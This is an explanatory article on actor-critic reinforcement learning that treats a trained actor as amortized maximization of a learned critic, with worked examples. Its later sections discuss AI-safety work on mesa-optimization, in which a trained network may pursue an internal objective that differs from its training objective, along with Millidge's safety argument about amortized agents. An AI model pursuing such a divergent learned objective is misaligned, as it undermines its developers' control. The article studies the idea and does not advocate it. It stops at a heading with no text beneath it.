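# Actor-Critic Policies as Amortized Maximization of a Learned Critic

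## Actors, critics and the problem of finding the best action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Actor-critic methods split this learning between a critic, which learns to score actions, and an actor, which learns to choose them. In deterministic policy gradient methods and their relatives, both are neural networks, and the actor learns from the critic's scores alone to output the action that the critic scores highest in each situation. Once trained, the actor replaces a search for that action that the agent would otherwise have to repeat every time it acts.

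Ian Witten described an actor-critic method in 1977. In 1983, Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson used another, made of two learning elements, to balance a pole on a moving cart. Methods that learn action scores without an actor largely displaced these designs in the 1990s, but researchers have since returned to them.

### States, rewards and action values

At each time step the agent observes the state $s$ of its surroundings (for a robot arm, perhaps the joint angles and a camera image), takes an action $a$, and receives a number, the reward $r$. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. The agent's goal is a high return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

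$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The action-value function $Q^{\pi}(s, a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. The state-value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ when the policy also picks the first action.

A delivery robot at a junction can turn left or right. Turning left gives a reward of 2 immediately and nothing afterwards. Turning right gives nothing for two steps and then a reward of 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is 2 for turning left and $0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 5 = 4.05$ for turning right. A robot that looked only at the immediate reward would turn left, which is the worse action. If it knows the two action values, it can choose the better action by comparing them, without looking ahead. The action that maximizes a function is its argmax, and a policy that always takes the argmax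 of $Q$ is a greedy policy.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) separates prediction (estimating the return of a fixed policy) from control (finding the best policy). Roughly, the critic handles prediction and the actor handles control.

### How a critic learns from its own estimates

The robot does not know these returns in advance. It could finish each run, add up what it received and average over many runs, but that is slow. Critics usually take a shortcut called bootstrapping: they learn from their own estimate of the next state's value. One step of experience yields a state, an action, a reward and a next state $s'$, and from these the algorithm builds the Bellman target

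$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

Training then adjusts the critic's weights to shrink the gap between $Q(s, a)$ and $y$, typically the squared difference. (To evaluate a particular policy rather than the best one, the algorithm replaces the maximum with the score of whatever action that policy would take in $s'$.)

Suppose the robot turns right, receives 0, and arrives in a state whose best action the critic scores at 4.0. The target for turning right is $0 + 0.9 \times 4.0 = 3.6$. If the critic had scored the turn at 3.0, training raises that score towards 3.6. The true value is 4.05, and the target falls short because the score for the next state was too low (it should have been 4.5). Scores that are too high also affect the target. If the critic had scored the next state at 6, the target would have been 5.4. Real rewards tend to correct such errors over many steps, but at any moment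 a bootstrapping critic is trained on targets that partly reflect its own errors.

Each update to the critic also changes the targets it is trained to match, which can make learning unstable. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, found that naive training of this sort was unstable in many environments. They computed the targets from separate copies of the networks, whose weights slowly follow the current ones. They also drew training examples at random from a large store of past steps. They could reuse these steps because the method is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy from actions taken by another, such as an older version of the same policy.

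### Four actions and seven joints

The Bellman target and the greedy policy both require maximizing over actions. This is easy in a maze with four moves, where an agent can compute all four scores and take the highest. The Deep Q-Network, which learned to play Atari games from screen pixels, works this way and needs no actor.

An arm with seven joints takes a real-valued command for each joint, so there is no list of actions to run through. One could make a list by allowing each joint only a few settings, but cutting each of $d$ dimensions into $i$ values produces $i^d$ actions (*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces*, 2015). Lillicrap and colleagues consider the coarsest case for the arm, where each joint can push one way, push the other way or do nothing, which gives $3^7 = 2187$ actions. A computer can still score that many, but three settings per joint is far too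 crude for fine control. Ten settings per joint give ten million actions, and a hundred give $10^{14}$. Dividing the actions this way also discards the information that neighbouring commands have similar effects.

When the actions can't be listed, the agent has to search for the best one. For a fixed state, the critic assigns a value to every point in a seven-dimensional space of commands, and the agent must find the point with the highest value. The critic is a neural network, so its value and gradient at any one point take little compute to evaluate, but in general no formula gives the location of the maximum. A training run of a million updates, each on a batch of a hundred stored steps, requires a hundred million of these searches, one for each Bellman target. Lillicrap and colleagues judged that optimizing afresh at every step was too slow to be practical with large networks.

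### Three ways out

**Restrict the critic.** If the critic can take only certain shapes, its peak can have a known location. Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues (2016), in *Continuous Deep Q-Learning with Model-based Acceleration*, proposed normalized advantage functions (NAF), which force the critic to be quadratic in the action:

$$Q(s, a) = V(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a - \mu(s))^{T} P(s)\,(a - \mu(s)).$$

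The network outputs $V(s)$, $\mu(s)$ and the matrix $P(s)$. Because $P(s)$ is positive definite, the second term lowers the score everywhere except at $a = \mu(s)$. The argmax is therefore always $\mu(s)$, and the maximum is $V(s)$.

The drawback is that the critic can represent only a single smooth hill in each state. Gu and colleagues acknowledged that this is more restrictive than a general network, but they reported faster learning than the actor-critic methods they compared it with. When a robot reaches into a bin with two objects, for example, moving towards either object is good and moving into the gap between them is bad, which a single hill can't represent.

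A less severe restriction dates from 1993, when Leemon Baird and Harry Klopf introduced wire-fitting. Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues (2025), in *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions*, revived it for deep networks under the name Q3C. For each state their network proposes a set of candidate actions $\hat{a}_i$ (the control points) with scores $\hat{Q}_i$, and the critic's score for any other action is a weighted average of the $\hat{Q}_i$, with weights

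$$w_i = \frac{1}{|a - \hat{a}_i|^2 + c_i\,(\hat{Q}_{\max} - \hat{Q}_i)}, \qquad c_i \ge 0.$$

An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so no action scores above $\hat{Q}_{\max}$. As $a$ approaches the best control point, that point's weight grows without limit and the average tends to $\hat{Q}_{\max}$. The maximum therefore lies at a control point, and we can find it by comparing the short list of control-point values. Such a critic can have many local maxima.

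Korkmaz and colleagues compared both kinds of restricted critic with TD3, a widely used actor-critic method, on simulated movement tasks. On a one-legged hopper, Q3C averaged a return of 3,206, TD3 3,113 and NAF 501. On a four-legged "ant", TD3 scored 5,168, Q3C 3,698 and NAF about −18. NAF's restriction to a single hill looks like a serious handicap on these tasks, while the more flexible Q3C is roughly competitive with an actor, though clearly worse on the ant.

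**Search at decision time.** The critic can keep any shape if the agent is willing to search whenever it needs a maximum. Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, took this route for robot arms that learned to pick objects out of a bin. An action in their system consists of a movement of the gripper in three dimensions, a rotation, commands to open or close the gripper, and a command to end the attempt. The search uses the cross-entropy method, which needs only scores and no slopes:

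1. Draw 64 candidate actions at random.
2. Score each of them with the critic.
3. Keep the best 6 and fit a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to them, so that its centre and spread match theirs.
4. Draw 64 new candidates from that Gaussian and score those.

QT-Opt stops after these two rounds, having used 128 critic evaluations per decision. The method works by concentrating the second batch where the first did well. It can still search in the wrong place if the six best candidates straddle two objects, because the centre of the Gaussian then falls in the gap between them, although some of the new candidates will land near each object. Kalashnikov and colleagues call the method "moderately robust to local optima for low-dimensional problems", which seems fair.

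The system used this search both to choose the robots' movements and to compute the maximum in every Bellman target, which took 1,000 parallel jobs. Seven robots collected 580,000 grasp attempts. A critic trained only on that stored data gave 87% success on objects absent from training, and training on a further 28,000 attempts with the current policy raised this to 96%. An earlier grasping system, trained on a separate set of 900,000 grasps, reached 78%. These results show that searching over a learned critic works on real hardware, but they are weak evidence on whether search beats an actor, because the earlier system did not plan beyond the next grasp and was not an actor-critic method of the kind discussed here. Kalashnikov and colleagues avoided an actor because such methods had a reputation for instability and repeated tuning runs at this scale would have been impractical.

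Lillicrap and colleagues trained a second network, $\mu(s)$, to output a high-scoring action directly. Their algorithm, DDPG, adjusts the actor's weights in the direction that raises the critic's score for the actor's output (the deterministic policy gradient). When the agent acts, it runs the actor once and does not use the critic. The actor's output also replaces the maximizing action in the Bellman target, which becomes $r + \gamma\, Q(s', \mu(s'))$.

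This is an instance of amortized optimization, which trains a network on many problems so that it can output solutions directly instead of searching for each one. Each state is a separate problem of finding the highest-scoring action, and the actor spreads the computation needed to solve these problems over its training. QT-Opt's search is direct optimization, which computes a solution to each problem when it arises by comparing or improving candidates.

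Using an actor also has drawbacks. The actor and critic learn at the same time, each from the other's unfinished output, and the combination can be sensitive to its settings. The actor also follows the critic's local gradient, so it can get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the best action. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions* (Jain, Kosaka and colleagues, 2024) shows this happening to a TD3 actor on a pendulum task. But the paper also notes that cross-entropy searches need many critic evaluations and struggle as the number of action dimensions grows, which is where a single pass through an actor is most attractive.

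### Critics that score actions and critics that score states

Many algorithms that people call actor-critic do something else. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, has a critic that estimates only the state value $V(s)$. Its actor outputs a probability distribution, and the agent samples an action from it and observes what follows. If the critic put the state's value at 5 and the return came to 7, the action did better than expected by 2, and training makes it more likely. The critic serves as a baseline that reduces noise in this comparison. (In practice it also fills in the part of the return that the agent has not yet observed.)

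A state-value critic does not take an action as input, so it has no gradient with respect to the action for the actor to follow. PPO uses this kind of critic, and its actor learns by trying actions and reinforcing the ones that turn out well. DDPG's critic does take an action as input, so the actor can move towards an action that has never been tried, relying on the critic's extrapolation. The arguments about amortized maximization apply to actors trained this way, including TD3's. They extend to soft actor-critic (SAC), whose actor outputs a distribution over actions but still learns from an action-value critic.

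### Two questions about the actor

Few people would object to calling QT-Opt's robot an optimizer, since it compares 128 candidate actions using an explicit score before every movement. A DDPG actor may output nearly the same action without comparing any candidates, and deleting its critic after training would not change its behaviour. Whether such an actor is an optimizer depends partly on whether an optimizer must search internally or only reliably tend to steer towards high-scoring outcomes. The definition of a mesa-optimizer does require internal search, since it describes a learned model that itself runs a search guided by an objective represented inside it.

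The critic can also be wrong. Suppose three actions are each worth 4, and the critic scores them at 3, 4 and 5. Any method that picks the highest-scoring action will choose the third and overestimate its value by 1, whether or not it uses an actor. Kalashnikov and colleagues found that a more cautious Bellman target, which uses the lower of two lagged critics' scores, raised grasp success from 63% to 81% in a system with no actor. An inaccurate critic does not always ruin the policy. Lillicrap and colleagues found that DDPG learned good policies on harder tasks even though its critics' estimates were worse there. An actor adds a second source of error, because it may miss the action the critic scores highest. It may also settle on actions that score well only because the critic is wrong about them, but whether that would show that the actor is seeking a high score is a separate question.

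## How an actor is trained to output the critic's best action

For any action the actor outputs, the critic's slope gives the direction in which a small change to the action would raise the score, and how steeply the score would rise. Training uses these slopes to adjust the actor's weights. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Silver, Lever and colleagues, 2014) provided the theory for this procedure. It proved that a policy without randomness has a usable gradient even when the agent has no model of its environment, which researchers had believed impossible.

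### The critic's slope times the actor's slope

Write $\mu_\theta(s)$ for the action that an actor with weights $\theta$ outputs in state $s$. The critic scores this action at $Q(s, \mu_\theta(s))$. Changing the weights changes the score only by changing the action, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, Q(s, \mu_\theta(s)) = \nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a Q(s, a)\big|_{a = \mu_\theta(s)}.$$

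The factor $\nabla_a Q$ is the critic's slope with respect to the action, which is seven numbers for an arm with seven joints. The factor $\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta$ is a table of how much each of the seven commands changes with each of the actor's weights. This table is large for a network with 130,000 weights, but backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, computes the product of the two factors without writing the table out.

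Each state calls for a different change to the weights. The algorithm averages these changes over states and takes a step of size $\eta$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\; \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a Q(s, a)\big|_{a = \mu_\theta(s)}\right].$$

This example is small enough to compute by hand. The two states, $s = 1$ and $s = 2$, are equally likely. The critic is $Q(s,a) = -(a - s^2)^2$, so the best action is 1 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. The actor has a single weight $\theta$ and outputs $a = \theta s$. The critic's slope with respect to $a$ is $2(s^2 - a)$, and the actor's slope with respect to $\theta$ is $s$. Training starts from $\theta = 0$ with a step size of 0.1 and goes as follows.

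| $\theta$ | State 1: critic's slope × actor's slope | State 2: critic's slope × actor's slope | Average | Next $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 8 × 2 = 16 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 4.4 × 2 = 8.8 | 4.5 | 1.35 |
| 1.35 | −0.7 × 1 = −0.7 | 2.6 × 2 = 5.2 | 2.25 | 1.575 |
| 1.8 | −1.6 × 1 = −1.6 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0 | 1.8 |

Each step halves the remaining distance to 1.8, so $\theta$ converges there. The actor then outputs 1.8 in state 1 and 3.6 in state 2. Neither is the best action for its state, and the critic's slope is still nonzero in both. Lowering $\theta$ would improve the action in state 1 and worsen the one in state 2, and at 1.8 the two effects cancel.

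### When the update follows the true gradient

It isn't obvious that raising the critic's scores in this way raises the agent's return. A robot that changes its gait will also reach different states, and the update makes no allowance for that. Silver and colleagues proved that it needs none, provided that $Q$ is the true action-value function $Q^\mu$ of the current policy. Their deterministic policy gradient theorem states that

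$$\nabla_\theta J(\mu_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho^\mu}\!\left[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a Q^\mu(s, a)\big|_{a = \mu_\theta(s)}\right],$$

where $J$ is the policy's expected return and $\rho^\mu$ weights each state by how often the policy visits it, with later visits discounted.

The value $Q^\mu$ already includes the consequences of an action. A small change to $\theta$ changes the current action, and $\nabla_a Q^\mu$ captures the full effect of changing that action, including its effect on the next state. The change to $\theta$ also changes the actions taken from the next state onwards, and the same reasoning applies to each of them. Adding up the contributions gives one term for every state the policy visits.

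This argument takes the derivative of the next state's probability density with respect to the action, so the density has to vary smoothly as the action changes. The supplement to *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* lists this requirement along with similar ones for the reward and the actor. A deterministic environment violates the requirement on the density. If the next state is exactly $s + a$, the density is an infinitely narrow spike, and *Deterministic Value-Policy Gradients* (2019) notes that its gradient with respect to the action is infinite or does not exist. The policy gradient may still exist, but proving it takes a different argument and may restrict the discount factor. *Deterministic Policy Gradients With General State Transitions* (2018) gives an example in which a small disturbance to the state can grow fourfold at every step, so the gradient of the state value is finite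 only when $\gamma$ is below 1/4, whereas Lillicrap and colleagues used 0.99. Physics simulators are usually deterministic, and actors still learn well in many of them, so I don't think this is a practical obstacle.

 The theorem as stated simply doesn't cover them.

Replacing $Q^\mu$ with a learned critic is a larger departure. Silver and colleagues warn that the resulting update need not follow the true gradient, or even point uphill. They also identify a class of critics, which they call compatible, whose errors do no harm. A critic with weights $w$ is compatible if it meets two conditions:

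1. At the actor's action, its slope is $\nabla_a Q_w(s,a) = \nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)^{T} w$.
2. The weights $w$ minimize the mean squared error between the critic's slope and the slope of $Q^\mu$.

In the two-state example, suppose that $-(a - s^2)^2$ gives the true action values, but the algorithm has to use a compatible critic instead. At $\theta = 0$ the true slopes are 2 in state 1 and 8 in state 2. The actor's slope is $s$, so the first condition forces the critic's slopes to be $w$ and $2w$. The best fit is $w = 3.6$, which gives slopes of 3.6 and 7.2. Both are wrong, but the update averages $1 \times 3.6$ and $2 \times 7.2$ to get 9, as before. The least-squares fit leaves only errors that cancel when the algorithm combines them into a change to $\theta$.

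For any deterministic actor there is a compatible critic of the form

$$Q_w(s,a) = (a - \mu_\theta(s))^{T}\, \nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)^{T} w + V(s).$$

This critic is linear in the action. Unless the slope is zero, the score keeps rising in one direction, so with unbounded actions there is no best action for the actor to output. Such a critic is useful only near the current action, where it shows which way to move, and can't serve as the objective of a search.

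The second condition is also hard to meet, because unbiased samples of the true slope are difficult to obtain. Silver and colleagues instead fitted $w$ by ordinary value learning, which satisfies the condition only approximately. All ten training runs still reached a good solution on a simulated octopus arm with 20 action dimensions. On a one-step problem with a quadratic cost, the deterministic method outperformed a stochastic actor-critic by a margin that grew with the number of action dimensions, reaching several orders of magnitude at 50. The deterministic update avoids the variance that comes from sampling actions. A stochastic method estimates its gradient from such samples, and for a Gaussian policy the variance of that estimate grows without limit as the policy's spread shrinks.

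### One training step of DDPG

DDPG gives up compatibility. Its critic is a deep network whose value can have many peaks across the actions in each state, and Lillicrap and colleagues acknowledge that using such a network removes any guarantee of convergence. One step of their algorithm runs as follows.

1. The agent observes the state $s$ and takes the action $\mu(s)$ plus some random noise, so that it tries actions other than the actor's own. The noise changes gradually from one step to the next, which suits bodies with momentum.
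2. It stores the state, action, reward and next state in the replay buffer, which holds up to a million steps and discards the oldest when full.
3. It draws 64 stored steps at random.
4. For each of them it computes the target $y = r + \gamma\, Q'(s', \mu'(s'))$, where $Q'$ and $\mu'$ are the target networks, the slow-moving copies of the critic and actor.
5. It adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and $y$.
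6. It runs the current actor on the same 64 states and changes the actor's weights along the average product of the two slopes.
7. It moves every weight of the target networks a thousandth of the way towards its current counterpart.

The critic and the actor learn from different actions in the same state. Suppose the stored action was a torque of 0.5 and the actor now outputs 0.3. The critic learns from the reward that followed 0.5. The actor's update uses the critic's slope at 0.3, an action the agent may never have tried in this state. If that slope is −2, the update lowers the torque. Step 5 fits the critic's values, but nothing in the procedure fits or checks its slopes. A smooth critic with accurate values over a range of actions will still have roughly accurate slopes there.

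A target network that closes a thousandth of the gap at each step takes about 700 steps to cover half the distance to a changed weight. This delay slows learning, but on some tasks agents perform much better with target networks than without them. Lillicrap and colleagues scored their agents on a scale where random actions get 0 and a planner with full access to the simulator gets 1. On a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, DDPG averaged 0.90 with target networks and about 0 without them. On a simple reaching task, both versions scored about 1.

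### From a best action to a distribution

DDPG remained hard to stabilize. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) attributed this to the interplay between the deterministic actor and the critic, and proposed SAC, whose actor outputs a probability distribution over actions. SAC also changes the agent's objective by adding $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy to the reward at each step. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is, and the temperature $\alpha$ sets the weight of the entropy term.

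With this objective, the ideal response to a critic is no longer a single action. It is the distribution

$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{Z(s)},$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Higher-scoring actions are more likely, and the temperature controls by how much. At $\alpha = 1$, an action that scores 4 is about 2.7 times as likely as one that scores 3. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it is about 22,000 times as likely. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on the argmax.

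The actor can usually produce only simple distributions, such as Gaussians. Training therefore brings its distribution $\pi$ as close as possible to $p$, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which amounts to minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) - Q(s,a)\big].$$

The term with $Q$ rewards high scores, and the term with $\log \pi$ penalizes a distribution that is too narrow. In state 1 of the example, where the critic is $-(a-1)^2$, the ideal distribution is a Gaussian centred at the argmax, 1, with variance $\alpha/2$, so the actor spreads its actions around the argmax. When a critic has two separate peaks, no Gaussian can match the ideal distribution, and minimizing this divergence often centres the actor's Gaussian near one peak.

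To train the actor, SAC computes the sampled action as a function of the state and a random number drawn beforehand. For a Gaussian, the action is the mean plus the standard deviation times the random number. The action then varies smoothly with the actor's weights, so the chain rule applies and the critic's slope $\nabla_a Q$ enters the update as it does in DDPG. Haarnoja and colleagues describe this as an extension of DDPG's gradient to stochastic policies.

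In their experiments, SAC learned to control a simulated humanoid on which DDPG made no progress. When they removed the randomness and the entropy term from SAC, results on the humanoid varied far more from one run to the next. After training, they usually replaced the distribution with its mean, which gave higher returns, so a deployed SAC actor often outputs a single action. The original method was sensitive to the temperature $\alpha$. A follow-up, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), adjusts $\alpha$ automatically to hold the average entropy near a chosen level. SAC is still a standard method, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats it as one of the major families of deep reinforcement learning.

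### Actor training as amortized optimization

*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) puts these algorithms in a common framework with other methods that train a network to predict solutions to optimization problems. Each context $x$ defines a problem, which is to find the $y$ that minimizes an objective $f(y; x)$. For an actor, the context is the state, $y$ is the action, and $f$ is the critic's score with its sign reversed. Amos calls finding $\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$ the max-Q problem.

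The framework classifies methods by two choices. One is whether the trained model can consult the objective while it produces an answer. A fully amortized model cannot, and the actors of DDPG and SAC are of this kind (single-pass actors). A semi-amortized model can, and iterative amortization, which refines an action over several steps with the critic's gradient, is an example. The other choice is the training loss. An objective-based loss is the average of $f$ at the model's own answers, so training needs no solved examples. For a deterministic actor, minimizing this loss means maximizing

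$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[Q(s, \mu_\theta(s))\big]$$

with the critic held fixed, and its gradient is the product of slopes derived above. Amos accordingly classifies the original deterministic policy gradient, DDPG and TD3 (a refinement of DDPG that counters overestimation) as objective-based amortization of the max-Q problem. SAC amortizes the related problem of finding the best distribution, and Amos shows that this reduces to the max-Q problem if the distribution must put all its probability on one action.

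Amos also makes the link to ordinary search explicit. If there is only one state and the actor's weights are its action, training the actor is identical to gradient ascent on the critic's score. With many states, training uses the changes that gradient ascent would have made to each action to update weights that all the states share. Training is therefore a search over weights that improves the actions for many states at once.

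I think this reading fits DDPG better than it fits the algorithm of Silver and colleagues.

 

A compatible critic is linear in the action, so no finite action maximizes it, even though the actor update has the same form as DDPG's. DDPG's critic can have a peak, and its actor's output is bounded, so there is a best action to approximate. The critic changes throughout training in response to new data and to the actor itself, so the actor may lag behind the critic's current best action.

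### The amortization gap

For a given critic, the amortization gap measures how far the actor falls short in a state:

$$\Delta(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - Q(s, \mu_\theta(s)).$$

The gap is in the same units as the critic's score. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the actor outputs an action with the highest score. The maximum does not depend on $\theta$, so raising the average score that a fixed critic gives the actor's actions lowers the average gap by the same amount.

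In the two-state example, the trained actor with $\theta = 1.8$ has these gaps:

- In state 1 it outputs 1.8 and the best action is 1, so the gap is $0.8^2 = 0.64$.
- In state 2 it outputs 3.6 and the best action is 4, so the gap is $0.4^2 = 0.16$.
- In state 3, which was absent from training, it outputs 5.4 and the best action is 9, so the gap is $3.6^2 = 12.96$.

The gaps in states 1 and 2 remain because the actor has only one weight, and no value of $\theta$ brings their average below 0.4. Adding a second weight $b$ would remove them, since the actor $a = \theta s + b$ outputs the best action in both states when $\theta = 3$ and $b = -2$. In state 3, this actor would output 7, which leaves a gap of 4, so a perfect fit to the training states does not ensure a small gap elsewhere. A search avoids this problem because it can evaluate the critic directly in state 3.

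Even an actor with enough weights to represent a neural critic's best action may output one with a lower value, because training can stop at a local maximum. The true maximum is also hard to find, so researchers have to estimate the gap in value by searching for better actions.

### Copying solutions found by search

An actor can also learn from solved examples. Someone first runs a search in many states, records the action $a^*(s)$ that it returns in each, and trains a network to reproduce those actions by minimizing

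$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\big\|a^*(s) - \mu_\theta(s)\big\|^2.$$

Amos calls this regression-based amortization. Guided policy search, a method for training robots, takes a similar approach, in which a controller computes good movements and a network learns to reproduce them. Behavioural cloning, which trains a network to imitate an expert, has the same form. If the expert is a person, no one needs to write down the objective behind the actions.

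The regression loss measures distance between actions and does not use the critic's scores. In the two-state example this makes no difference, because the critic falls off equally fast in both states, and copying the best actions 1 and 4 also gives $\theta = 1.8$. If the critic in state 1 is instead $-9(a-1)^2$, an error there lowers the score nine times as much. The best actions are the same, so regression still gives 1.8, with an average gap of 2.96. Objective-based training gives $\theta \approx 1.31$, which makes the action less accurate in state 2 but more accurate in state 1 and lowers the average gap to 1.38.

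Regression also works poorly when a state has several equally good solutions. If actions −1 and 1 both reach an object and a search returns each half the time, the squared error is lowest at 0, which may reach neither. An objective-based actor moves towards one of the two good actions. On the other hand, a thorough search can find the highest of several peaks, and a network trained on its results can learn to output actions that an actor following local slopes would never have reached. But this requires solving many problems before training can begin, and for an actor-critic method the solutions go out of date whenever the critic changes.

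### Changing the critic after training

Both kinds of training can produce exactly the same network. In the original two-state example, both produce the actor $a = 1.8s$, a formula that contains no reference to the critic.

Suppose we freeze this actor and replace the critic with $-(a+s)^2$. The best action in state 1 is now −1, and a search over the new critic would find it immediately. The frozen actor still outputs 1.8, so its amortization gap in that state rises from 0.64 to $2.8^2 = 7.84$.

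If objective-based training resumes with the new critic and the same step size, $\theta$ moves from 1.8 to 0.4, then to −0.3, and converges to −1. The actor then outputs the best action in every state, including state 3, because a single weight can represent the new solution, $a = -s$.

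## The view that the actor is optimized but does not optimize

A frozen actor doesn't respond when the critic changes. On one view this is expected, because the actor never optimized anything and is only the product of gradient descent, which did. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) provides the definition behind this view. It examines when a trained network is itself an optimizer, and what could go wrong if the network's objective differs from the one its programmers used to train it.

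### Optimizers and bottle caps

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies or policies) for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense because it searches a network's possible weights for ones that lower a loss. A route planner that compares journeys by length is also an optimizer.

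Whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, so behaviour alone can't settle the question. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it runs no algorithm. The optimizer is the designer, who searched through possible shapes for one that would hold water. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues say that training reduces an image classifier's errors, but that the classifier generally doesn't optimize anything itself.

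When a network is trained, the base optimizer is the training process, usually gradient descent, and the base objective is the criterion it uses to choose between networks. If the resulting network runs a search guided by an objective represented inside it, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective guiding its search is the mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".) No programmer writes the mesa-objective. It is whatever internal objective gave good results in training, so it can differ from the base objective. For example, an agent that learns to solve mazes in which every exit door is red might end up searching for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which until it entered a maze with blue doors.

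The behavioural objective is the one a system appears to pursue, judged from outside. Hubinger and colleagues define it as what a perfect form of inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from behaviour) would recover. Arguably everything has one, even a brick, because one objective always fits: score 1 for doing exactly what the system does and 0 for anything else. For an actor $\mu$ this is

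$$Q_{\text{trivial}}(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \mu(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and $\mu$ outputs its argmax in every state. An actor with random weights passes this test as easily as a trained one, so it means very little that an actor maximizes *some* function. A trained actor usually has a more informative behavioural objective too. An observer might summarize a walking robot's movements as "go forward fast". But this doesn't give the actor a mesa-objective, which needs an internal search to guide.

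### Looking for a search and an objective in a frozen actor

A trained DDPG actor for the seven-joint arm outputs one set of seven commands and generates no alternatives to compare it with. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett (2019) pointed out that a small network steering an agent towards keys in a maze performs only one real selection, a final maximum over its output layer. A DDPG actor doesn't have this step, because its output is already the action.

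Timings give some idea of how much computation an amortized model skips. Amos timed a network that predicts solutions to the optimization problems inside a variational autoencoder, a model that learns compressed descriptions of images. The network handled 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. The network is too fast to be repeating the solver's procedure, although the timings don't rule out a much faster search learned in training.

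The critic, which supplies the objective, is a separate network, and deleting it leaves the actor's actions unchanged. Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the definition above, made the general version of this argument in *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019). A policy makes each decision without the reward signal, which training uses only to adjust the policy between decisions. Mikulik concluded that the reward can't be the policy's objective, since "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to." A DDPG actor is even further from the reward, because it never receives it, even in training.

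The actor also does not need to keep the critic's scores in some other form. Suppose two critics both peak at $a = s$, but one falls off equally on both sides and the other falls off a hundred times faster below the peak than above it. The formula $a = s$ is a perfect actor for both. If a fault makes the action $s$ impossible, a search over the second critic will choose an action slightly above $s$, but the formula gives only the location of the peak and contains nothing that favours one side over the other.

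Deleting the critic shows that the actor doesn't consult it, but leaves open whether the actor runs some other kind of search. A mesa-optimizer has its own objective, and Hubinger and colleagues note that a trained model's output no longer depends on the base objective once training is over. For an actor, the base objective is the critic's average score. If training had built a small planner into the actor's layers, that planner would also keep working without the critic.

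The case against such a search is partly that the design doesn't include one and partly that the task may not reward one. Hubinger and colleagues observe in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a chapter of the same work, that a few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so gradient descent need not produce a mesa-optimizer for it. They also concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition and that neural networks are hard to interpret, so it would be difficult to check any particular model. For a small network that maps joint angles to torques, the view still seems a sensible default.

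### Millidge's safety argument

Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, drew a similar distinction and argued that it matters for safety. His standard example of a direct optimizer is a chess program that builds a new tree of possible continuations before every move. An amortized optimizer, in his account, uses a dataset of problems and successful solutions to learn a function from problems to solutions, then applies that function to new problems. Millidge classifies as amortized those reinforcement learning methods that learn values or policies without planning, which puts actors in this class.

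He argues that such agents don't optimize for reward when they act, but repeat and generalize behaviour that led to reward in the past. His safety argument is that extra compute affects direct and amortized optimizers differently. With enough compute, a direct optimizer can behave arbitrarily differently from how it behaved before. For example, a chess search with more time examines more continuations and may find a move unlike any it has played. An amortized optimizer with more compute only gets better at modelling the solutions in its data.

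One of Millidge's examples is asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to make AI safe. The training data contain no such book, but they do contain speculation about what one might include. A perfect model of the data would therefore produce more such speculation, however much compute went into it.

Millidge concluded that if dangerous behaviour is rare in the data, more compute should make an amortized agent safer, and the main remaining risk is that it generalizes wrongly. He expected its behaviour in unfamiliar situations to stay close to earlier behaviour and to change predictably as networks grow. He thought sudden jumps in capability from very little data were less likely, because the returns to compute and data diminish steadily. He therefore judged amortized agents "likely much safer overall", and said their designers have to think about the dataset as well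 as the reward. He was uncertain how much of this would apply to future systems, which he expected to combine amortization with planning, as AlphaGo does.

### An actor with no solutions to copy

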